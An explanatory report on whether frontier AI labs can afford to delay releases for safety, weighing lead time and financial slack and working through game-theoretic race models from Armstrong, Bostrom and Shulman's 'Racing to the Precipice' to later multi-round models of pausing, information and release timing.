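# Can AI labs afford to delay a release for safety? The role of profits and lead time

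## What does a lab give up when it delays a release?

A few companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Occasionally, one of them delays a release for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

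According to a common argument, a developer will delay a release for safety only if it has money to spare and is far enough ahead that no rival will overtake it in the meantime. Cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would threaten both conditions because they follow close behind the leaders and pull prices down. If the argument is right, voluntary caution depends on a few firms staying rich and ahead. Judging it requires knowing what a developer gives up by delaying, which depends on when in a model's life the developer stops.

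### Where a developer can wait

The earliest stage a lab can delay is pretraining, when a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls this the most expensive and slowest part of the work. During a delay here, the next model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it, but its developer cannot use it either. Anthropic chose this stage in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next flagship model would start in January instead of November. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

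Developers can also stop partway through training. In August 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Once a model works, the developer's own staff and systems usually get it first, a stage called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through such a period. A delay at this stage keeps engineers from writing code and running experiments with the model, so the lab loses research speed rather than sales. Anthropic's new rule imposes this kind of delay by making a freshly trained model wait 14 days before it may help to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing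 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Internal deployment also gets little outside scrutiny. Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether companies test internal models as thoroughly as released ones, so faults may come to light only after something has failed.

Next, a company may give a few selected organisations access to the model. If it delays this step, it gives up their fees and feedback. The public may also lose some protection, because a model that is good at finding security flaws could help those organisations that make software to repair their products before attackers get anything similar.

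The last stage is general release, when ordinary customers can use the model. GPT-6.1 Astra stopped short of this stage, and GPT-4 did so for a while. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company held GPT-4 back for six months while it studied the model's risks and refined it. A company that delays only general release forgoes revenue but can still use the model to build the next one. Of the 20 researchers in that interview study who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One of them mentioned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Competitors cannot easily distil a model that they cannot query. Delaying general release can therefore preserve a developer's lead or even protect it,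 while delaying pretraining directly reduces it.

### What waiting costs

The obvious loss is sales. Some are only postponed, as when a customer who wanted the model in March buys it in May, but others are lost for good. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, draws on the economics of first movers to explain why. An early product creates switching costs for its users, and its maker gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and research talent.

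After a delay, a lab can't easily tell which sales it lost and which it only postponed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because the company was unsure of its safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the choice had "real commercial consequences". Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's early users would have chosen Claude if Anthropic had not waited, or how many of them would have stayed.

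A developer that delays a release also loses lead time, because rivals keep working while it waits. Lead time is the number of months a rival would need to match the developer's best model.

A lab must also keep paying for computing contracts while it delays a release. InterCapital, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing of May 2026, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use SpaceX's computing clusters. Over a six-week delay, those payments would come to about $1.7 billion. Anthropic could not avoid them by cancelling, because either side must give 90 days' notice to end the contract. Not all of this is a cost of the delay, since the same chips can serve existing customers and run smaller experiments. The payments are hardest to meet when the lab was counting on revenue from the delayed model to cover them.

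A lab may give up less by delaying than it seems. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers also have advantages, because they can build on the leader's research, see what the market wants and wait until the rules are clearer. Some of the business literature they cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where that is true, speed is worth less. Waiting can also save a company money if it prevents an accident, a lawsuit or damage to its reputation.

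### Two different limits

Lead time limits a delay in one way and money in another. Financial slack is the cash and profit that a firm has beyond what it needs to meet its obligations and stay competitive. Suppose that a lab has a lead of *L* months and spare cash *S*, and that each month of waiting costs it *k*, counting both the bills that continue and the income that doesn't arrive. Its nearest rival draws level after *L* months. Its spare cash runs out after *S*/*k* months. The longest it can wait without hitting either limit is the smaller of the two:

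longest delay = min(*L*, *S*/*k*)

Suppose two hypothetical labs each want four more months of safety testing, at a cost of $100 million a month. Lab A is six months ahead of everyone, so it would still be in front after the tests. But it has only $300 million to spare and would run out of money after three months, and another month of lead wouldn't help. Lab B has $20 billion to spare, enough to pay for more than sixteen years of waiting, but its closest rival is two weeks behind. After four months, Lab B would be three and a half months behind that rival, and another billion dollars wouldn't change that.

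The formula assumes that the developer makes no progress during the delay, which is roughly true if it has put off pretraining but much less true if it has only put off a general release. The formula also treats *L* and *S* as fixed. In practice, money pays for the chips and staff that produce a lead, and investors may well lend to Lab A because it is ahead.

### Where the argument comes from

The half about the lead is older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a formal model in which the leader takes more safety precautions the larger its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, if several projects are close to building a powerful AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice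 safety for a better chance of winning.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom imagined that the work needed to control an advanced system takes six months and can only begin once the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful team. Bostrom expected that if enough competitors were close to the lead, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. He also described a frontrunner with "enough slack" to accept a safer but less efficient system. The slack he had in mind was a lead in technology or computing power, and had little to do with cash.

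Askell and colleagues treated AI developers as ordinary companies with products, customers and costs, and described the rush to release as a collective action problem. Every developer may prefer that they all wait rather than all rush. But each has a reason to rush whatever the others do, because it gains if they wait and avoids falling behind if they rush. So they all rush and end up with the result they like less.

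They also wrote down when waiting is nonetheless rational. Let *p* be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will develop responsibly. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. The company should be responsible when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

A lab with a long lead loses less by being cautious alone, which raises *b*. Askell and colleagues therefore expected a close race to make the problem worse and a wide gap to relieve the pressure on the leading company. But even in this early and sympathetic statement, a lead helps but isn't strictly required, because there are other ways to satisfy the inequality. If *a* is larger than *c*, enough trust in the rival will satisfy it. A law that punishes carelessness will also satisfy it, by lowering *c* and *d*.

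Some people doubted from the start how well this picture fits real companies. Miles Brundage, later one of Askell's co-authors, wrote in a reply printed with *Superintelligence 28* that customers might reward safer firms, and that safety and usefulness might go together. If so, safety work would recover part of its cost. Askell and colleagues often assumed, as a worst case, that only profit motivates companies, though they said they did not find this plausible. But they also pointed out that buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company with no rivals could therefore still spend too little on safety, and a company with enough of a lead to delay a release may lack a reason to do so.

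By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They accepted that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios listed Chinese open-weight models that were closing the gap among the obstacles to a slowdown. Shakeel Hashim had already explained this obstacle in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released an open-weight model slightly behind the best American ones, with no sign of safety testing in its documentation. Hashim thought this was irresponsible and regretted that it strengthened the case for American firms to cut corners, since they could argue that releasing another dangerous model makes little difference if such models will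 exist anyway.

### What would count against it

If money and a lead are preconditions for delay, a developer that lacks either one will not delay. This is a strong claim, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Whether a developer with both can be relied on to wait is a separate question, but people who hope that a rich and careful leader will set the pace need that to be true as well. A developer can have money, a lead, both or neither, which gives four combinations.

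| | Ahead of rivals | Not ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Money to spare** | A rushed launch would show that money and a lead together are not sufficient | A delay would show that a lead is not necessary |
| **Little money** | A delay would show that money is not necessary | A delay would show that neither is necessary |

Cases where a rich leader waits or a poor laggard rushes fit the argument, but they are weak evidence for it. They would fit equally well if money and a lead only helped, or if something else decided the matter, such as the law or the temperament of the people in charge. A counterexample would not disprove the weaker claim that money and a lead help. To test that claim, we need to check whether developers that have them wait more often or for longer.

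Real cases rarely fit neatly into one cell. Nearly every frontier developer has a little cash and a few weeks' lead over somebody, so a short pause is a poor test. A delay is evidence against the need for a lead only if it lasts longer than the lead did. Companies also act on the lead they believe they have, which may be wrong, and they can describe a delay as a safety measure when the model was disappointing or computing power was short. A quick launch counts as rushed only if the developer had some reason to think the model unsafe. Anthropic announced its six-week delay of pretraining eleven days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, so the delay doesn't test whether a lab needs money to delay. Whether it tests the need for a lead depends on how close Anthropic's rivals were that month.

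## How does a lead affect safety in the basic race model?

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, formalizes the claim that a developer needs a lead before it can be cautious. It models a race to build the first powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and researchers still build on it or dispute it.

### The rules of the race

Several teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is

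score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the winner chose a safety level of *s* = 0.25, for example, the chance of disaster is 75%.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

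Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, explain that enmity might be high because the teams are already enemies or because the loser has a lot to lose. The United States took risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get there first, and it would presumably have taken fewer if the rival had been Britain. Two companies that bear each other no ill will can also have high enmity in this sense, if the winner will take most of the market.

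### From lead to safety

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ (delta). The leader chooses some level of safety *s*. The second team can make up the gap only by being less careful, so to win it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. It gives up only if

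*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*

Taking *s* from both sides and rearranging gives

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

If the leader chooses more safety than this, the second team undercuts it, the leader cuts its own safety in reply, and so on down. The cutting stops at Δ/*e*, where the second team no longer gains by continuing. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it already wins. Safety can't exceed 1, so the full result is

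leader's safety = min(1, Δ/*e*)

If the enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the second team can beat a leader with a safety of 0.6 by setting its own safety just under 0.4. Competing is then worth almost 0.4 to the second team. Giving up is worth one minus the enmity, times the leader's safety, or 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the second team competes. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.25, the second team can win only with a safety below 0.05, and giving up is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The second team then gains nothing by competing, so the leader has no reason to cut safety further, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the gap or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.5. At the original enmity, a gap of 0.8 or more would give complete safety.

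Suppose complete safety takes ten months of work. A gap of 0.2 is then a two-month lead, and the leader spends two and a half months on safety. It can spend longer than its lead because the second team does some safety work too. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the second team's safety as (1 − *e*) × Δ/*e*, which is half a month here. The two teams then finish at the same time, and in the model the leader wins ties. With an enmity of 1, the second team does no safety work, so the leader can wait exactly as long as its lead.

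Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the condition above depends only on the second team's. Suppose the leader didn't mind losing at all, while the second team still had an enmity of 0.8. The teams would still stop cutting safety at 0.25, because at each step the leader would rather win with slightly less safety than let a less careful team win. The leader would do better if it could bind itself to complete safety. The second team would then overtake it with a safety of just under 0.8, and a disaster would be far less likely. A leader with an enmity of 0.8 would not make that commitment, because it would value that outcome at only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 from winning.

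### More rivals

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), to see what happens with more teams. When μ is high, differences in capability are large compared with how much safety slows a team down, so a team gains little by skimping on it. When μ is near zero, the winner depends on who takes the fewest precautions, so no team takes any.

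With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is 0.6, two teams are on average 0.2 apart, while the top two of five teams are only 0.1 apart. With an enmity of 0.8, the expected safety falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 87.5%. (Dividing the average gap by *e* works here because no gap can exceed 0.6, so the leader never reaches complete safety. For larger values of μ the formula is longer, but extra teams still add risk.)

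Only the second-place team limits the leader's safety. A third team further back has no effect, and ten teams close behind reduce safety no more than one would. Extra teams still matter because they make it more likely that a rival is close to the leader.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since nobody could beat it by taking fewer precautions. The model does not capture Askell and colleagues' concern about harm to outsiders, because it assumes that the developer loses everything in a disaster.

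Extra rivals reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only a weak team then takes large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.8 and μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.1% to 0.2%. If the teams all knew each other's capabilities, the same change would raise the chance from about 8% to 18%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful step, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

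### Knowing where the others stand

The most surprising result concerns what teams know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8.

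| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 0.6 | Five teams, μ = 0.6 | Two teams, μ = 3 | Five teams, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 62.5% | 85% | 0% | 25% |
| Only its own | 77.8% | 88.1% | 12% | 40.5% |
| Everyone's | 75% | 87.5% | 24.3% | 47.2% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own. The broader claim in the paper's abstract, that the danger increases the more teams know about each other, does not always hold. When μ is 0.6, teams that know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own are slightly safer than teams that know only their own. When μ is 3 and there are two teams, the same knowledge doubles the risk.

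The reason is that which teams take risks depends on what they know. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so a careless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, which is rare when μ is high. If teams know each other's capabilities too, even a strong leader cuts its safety when a rival is close behind. At high μ, close races are more common than races in which all the teams are weak.

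Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the result also depends on luck. In the original model the team with the best score always wins, but in theirs a weaker team sometimes wins. The more luck there is, the less a team gains by cutting corners. In their model, knowing about rivals was more dangerous than not knowing only when small differences in performance were very likely to decide the race.

They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. President Eisenhower had put little emphasis on the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then gave it priority, and the first American satellite went up four months later. Learning that the race was close had sped it up. In the race to build long-range missiles, the United States sped up because it didn't know its rival's position. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union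 was far ahead, so the United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but two examples chosen to fit a model can't show how often either effect occurs.

Even in this model, a developer can be careful without a lead if it doesn't know that it lacks one. With two teams and μ at 0.6, teams that know nothing each choose a safety of 0.375, even if they are tied. With full knowledge, tied teams choose 0. AI companies probably have partial knowledge, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones kept in-house.

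A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, also objected that a lab may invest much more in safety once its leaders believe their own work is close to being dangerous. If so, learning about its own progress could make a lab more careful. The model leaves out this effect because each team chooses its level of safety in advance.

### Testing the assumptions

That objection points to the model's biggest simplification, its single round. A team cannot pause, see whether its rival pauses too, and then decide whether to go on. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that the model therefore leaves out questions of observing and coordinating with rivals. Later models include them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, two firms choose at every moment how fast to go, and may stop altogether.

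People seem to take more risks when they fall behind in a race played over several rounds, though the evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised the risk of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

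However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The effect of being ahead, measured after rounds in which both players had made the safe choice, was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The opponent's previous choice was a more reliable predictor. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race model affects everyone.

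The model also assumes that any increase in safety slows a team down. This assumption is still common, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rival countries, calls safety "a tax on capability". But some safety work also makes a product more useful, as Brundage suggested. Suppose that, for this reason, the first 0.3 of safety does not slow a team down. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader could then choose 0.5 instead of 0.25, because the second team would gain no speed by going below 0.3. A lead would still increase safety, but teams with no gap between them would choose 0.3 instead of 0.

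The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. That may suit a race to a single decisive invention, but it suits AI companies less well, since several of them can release dangerous models within months of each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes less care. If both teams' precautions count equally and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, their formula raises the chance of disaster in the two-team example from 62.5% to 77.5%. A leader that waits may therefore improve safety less than the basic model implies, because its rival's system can still do damage.

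### Where money could enter

The model doesn't include the teams' cash, customers or expenses. The size of the prize doesn't affect the leader's safety. If winning and a rival's victory were both worth a thousand times as much to each team, both sides of the second team's inequality would grow by the same factor, and the leader's safety would stay at Δ/*e*.

Money can still matter indirectly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) treats it as one of the resources that make up a team's capability, along with talent. A rich team could therefore buy a larger lead, or buy its rivals. One of the LessWrong commenters concluded that people should hope for a monopoly with enough money to absorb most researchers and smaller groups. In both cases, money makes the leader safer only by widening its lead, so spending by the second team would make the leader less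 safe.

How the teams divide the winnings affects safety more directly. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the model, under which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits from the AI. Losing is then less bad, because some of the winner's gains go to causes the loser values. Suppose all teams pledge half the prize, and each finds a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, an enmity of 0.8 falls to an effective 0.5, and with a gap of 0.2 the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.32, even though it gives away half its winnings, because a disaster is less likely.

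All of this concerns money that the teams hope to win or have already turned into capability, whereas the argument about financial slack concerns money that a company needs to get through a delay. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), comes slightly closer to that argument, because developers that follow safety procedures pay a separate cost as well as moving more slowly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety work only slows teams down, and no team can run out of money. Lab A, the hypothetical company with a six-month lead and enough cash for three months, would therefore finish its four months of safety tests in that model.

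## When do later race models predict that the leader will wait?

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race as a single round, in which a longer lead never makes the leader less careful. In a race that runs over time, a leader can pause and restart, and its rival may slow down too or use the pause to overtake. Later models that include some of these possibilities make different predictions about what a leader will do, and in one of them a long lead can make the leader less willing to wait.

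### Letting safety research catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. If that firm goes further, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

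This model includes profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α (alpha) as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate β (beta) as its rival's rises. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety research, their profits grow at only *g* times that rate, but they run no risk. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which disaster strikes beyond the line, and suppose for simplicity that it is constant. Two level firms are then better off keeping to the safe speed together if the danger outweighs the extra growth:

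λ > (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

A firm whose rival will race regardless has more to lose by slowing down, because its rival's progress eats into its profit either way. It slows down alone only if

λ > (1 − *g*) × α

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. If λ is below 0.5, a firm gains by racing even when its rival keeps to the safe speed, so the firms race. If λ is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival never does, so permanent racing is not stable. Between the cutoffs, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps pace with that research gives up less growth.

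The paper works through a case in the middle range, where the danger is equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9. One firm is at the safety line and leads its rival by 0.1 units of capability. If the rival will race forever, racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's current profit. Slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the leader races at once. If the rival will instead slow down once it draws level, waiting is worth about 0.37 by the model's formulas, so the leader waits.

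A leader that waits here gives up its whole lead, because the follower runs at full speed until it has caught up. The leader won't wait if its capabilities are already far beyond the level that safety research can handle so far, because existing AI systems stay dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to make them safe.

The weakest assumption is that safety research advances at a fixed speed, at no cost to the firms, toward a threshold that both can observe. Real labs pay for much of this research and disagree about how much of it a given AI system needs. On the other hand, the firms in the race model care only about their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would wait more readily.

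### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The agreement to go slowly is harder to keep if firms can see only each other's released models. Suppose each firm uses a model internally for six months before release, and a firm doing safety research again advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly starts racing will be three months ahead when its rival can first notice, six months later. The rival can then race too, but at equal speeds it never closes the gap.

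In the middle range of danger, firms therefore keep to the safe speed only if this lag is short enough. The lag makes no difference when the danger is very low, because firms race anyway, or when the danger is high enough that each firm would slow down on its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their internal models.

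In the basic model, by contrast, knowing about rivals often increased the danger, because a leader could use that knowledge only to judge how little care it could get away with. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use it to make their own restraint depend on their rival's.

### Whether a bigger disaster slows the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy. In this model, deploying an AI worth *V* costs *I*. The AI works with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two players expect

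leader: π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π) × *D*

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π × *V* is greater than *I*. Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 50. A player will deploy once the AI is worth 12.5, although it expects a loss until the AI reaches the break-even value of 25. If *D* doubles to 100, the break-even value rises to 37.5, but the player still deploys at 12.5.

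The danger cancels out because the follower's payoff assumes that the leader has already deployed, so someone deploys now in either case. Tan's model has no option for both players to wait and deploy a safer system later. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is taken as given. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that stops reduces the danger, so the size of the danger matters. The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whether someone else will go ahead anyway.

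Tan's model also shows how concern about safety can shorten a leader's wait. A player that thinks itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, worth *D* times the difference in their chances of success. The more such a player fears a disaster, the stronger this reason is and the sooner it deploys. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, and *D* is 50, it deploys once the AI is worth 5.6. Without the extra reason, it would wait until the AI was worth 11.1.

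### What the laggard does

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works out the laggard's choice separately from the leader's. Two rival countries each choose once between racing, with a 15% chance of losing control of their AI if they win, and pausing to make it safe. Let Δ be the front-runner's lead, and let σ (sigma) be the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is high, a lead counts for less. If both countries make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

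1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

If σ is 0.1, the front-runner has a 73% chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 and a 95% chance with a lead of 0.3. If only the laggard races, it gains 0.15 on the front-runner, whose chances fall to 38% with the smaller lead and 82% with the larger one.

The model measures the cost of a disaster against the value of a safe win, so a cost of 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is worth nothing, the paper's formulas give these outcomes:

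| Cost of a disaster | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 3.5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause | Both pause |

The longer lead makes the front-runner more careful, because it will probably win even if it pauses, but it also makes the laggard more reckless. If the front-runner pauses, a laggard that is 0.3 behind can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing, nearly four times as high. A laggard that is only 0.1 behind can raise its chance from 27% to 62%, little more than double, and it has more to lose in a disaster. So at a cost of 3.5, the two countries can trust each other to pause when they are close but not when they are far apart.

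The leader's pause still reduces the danger. If both race, the chance of disaster is 15%. If a leader with a lead of 0.3 pauses, a disaster can happen only if the laggard wins, so the chance is 15% of 18%, or just under 3%. More uncertainty can also lead both countries to pause instead of racing, as they do when σ is 0.2, the lead is 0.1 and the disaster cost is 2.

The model had not been peer-reviewed. It leaves out profits and has only one round, so a leader can't pause until the laggard comes close and then start again. A country that "pauses" in the model works more slowly and carefully but can still win, and it loses less of its lead than a country that really stopped would.

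Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled a race over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, waiting in that race lets the players learn more about a risky technology before they use it. A leader may then wait for information as well as safety research.

An older model, *To regulate or not*, has no leader at the start, but it shows how careful players can lose out to reckless ones. An unsafe player moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, and with probability *p* it loses everything it has won. Two unsafe players finish sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its share of the prize only with probability 1 − *p*. In a short race, where the prize matters most, they would do better if both played safe whenever

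*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

A safe player who meets an unsafe one gets no prize, however. If a player is equally likely to meet either kind, safety pays only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but the population shifts toward unsafe play.

The length of the race changes this result because players also earn income in each round, which can support caution when the final prize is far off. In the paper's example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market pays 4 per round. Averaged over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the income, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01 per round. At a risk of 60%, unsafe play dominates the short race, while safe strategies dominate the long one.

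The players in this model copy whichever strategy earns more, which poorly describes a company that plans ahead. They also all compete with one another on equal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead gave a few players many competitors and most players only a few. Unsafe play became less common across almost the whole range of risks and speeds they tested.

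### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

AI labs race partly because each hopes to take the prize from the others, and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes. In the model, three identical labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

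In the main calculation, the labs spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06% of their computing power on it and finish in 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The share of this difference that the prize explains depends on which cause Gan removes first. If a head start first stops affecting who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest for the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the difference. Neither cause has a single correct share because their effects multiply. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders,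 but this average drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether real labs face one that strong.

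Each lab also fixes its research share for the whole race, so none can pull ahead, wait and then resume. Gan does test one lab holding back alone. When that lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

In this model, each surviving lab keeps something of value even if it loses, and the main calculation sets the prize for winning at three times that value. If the two were equal, the labs would cut research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. A firm that would keep a valuable business whoever wins therefore has less reason to race. But the model leaves out the income that labs earn from customers during the race, so it can't show whether that income would pay for a delay.

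The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each new lab instead brings its own computing power. If it also adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

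Complete openness would have the opposite effect. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed set by the common rule. Real open releases are less reassuring, because they come late and labs keep some research private.

### Choosing a release date

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, looks only at general release. Two firms each improve a model over time, and better models are less harmful. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, 70% in the main example. A firm that had no rival and ignored the harm would release at time 2.40, when its model had reached 91% of the best possible quality. That is close to the best date for society, 2.64. With a rival, the firms release at 0.38, when quality is only 32%, because each fears that the other will go first. Competition therefore causes most of the hurry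 in this example. By the paper's formula for larger industries, a third firm would bring the release forward to about 0.17.

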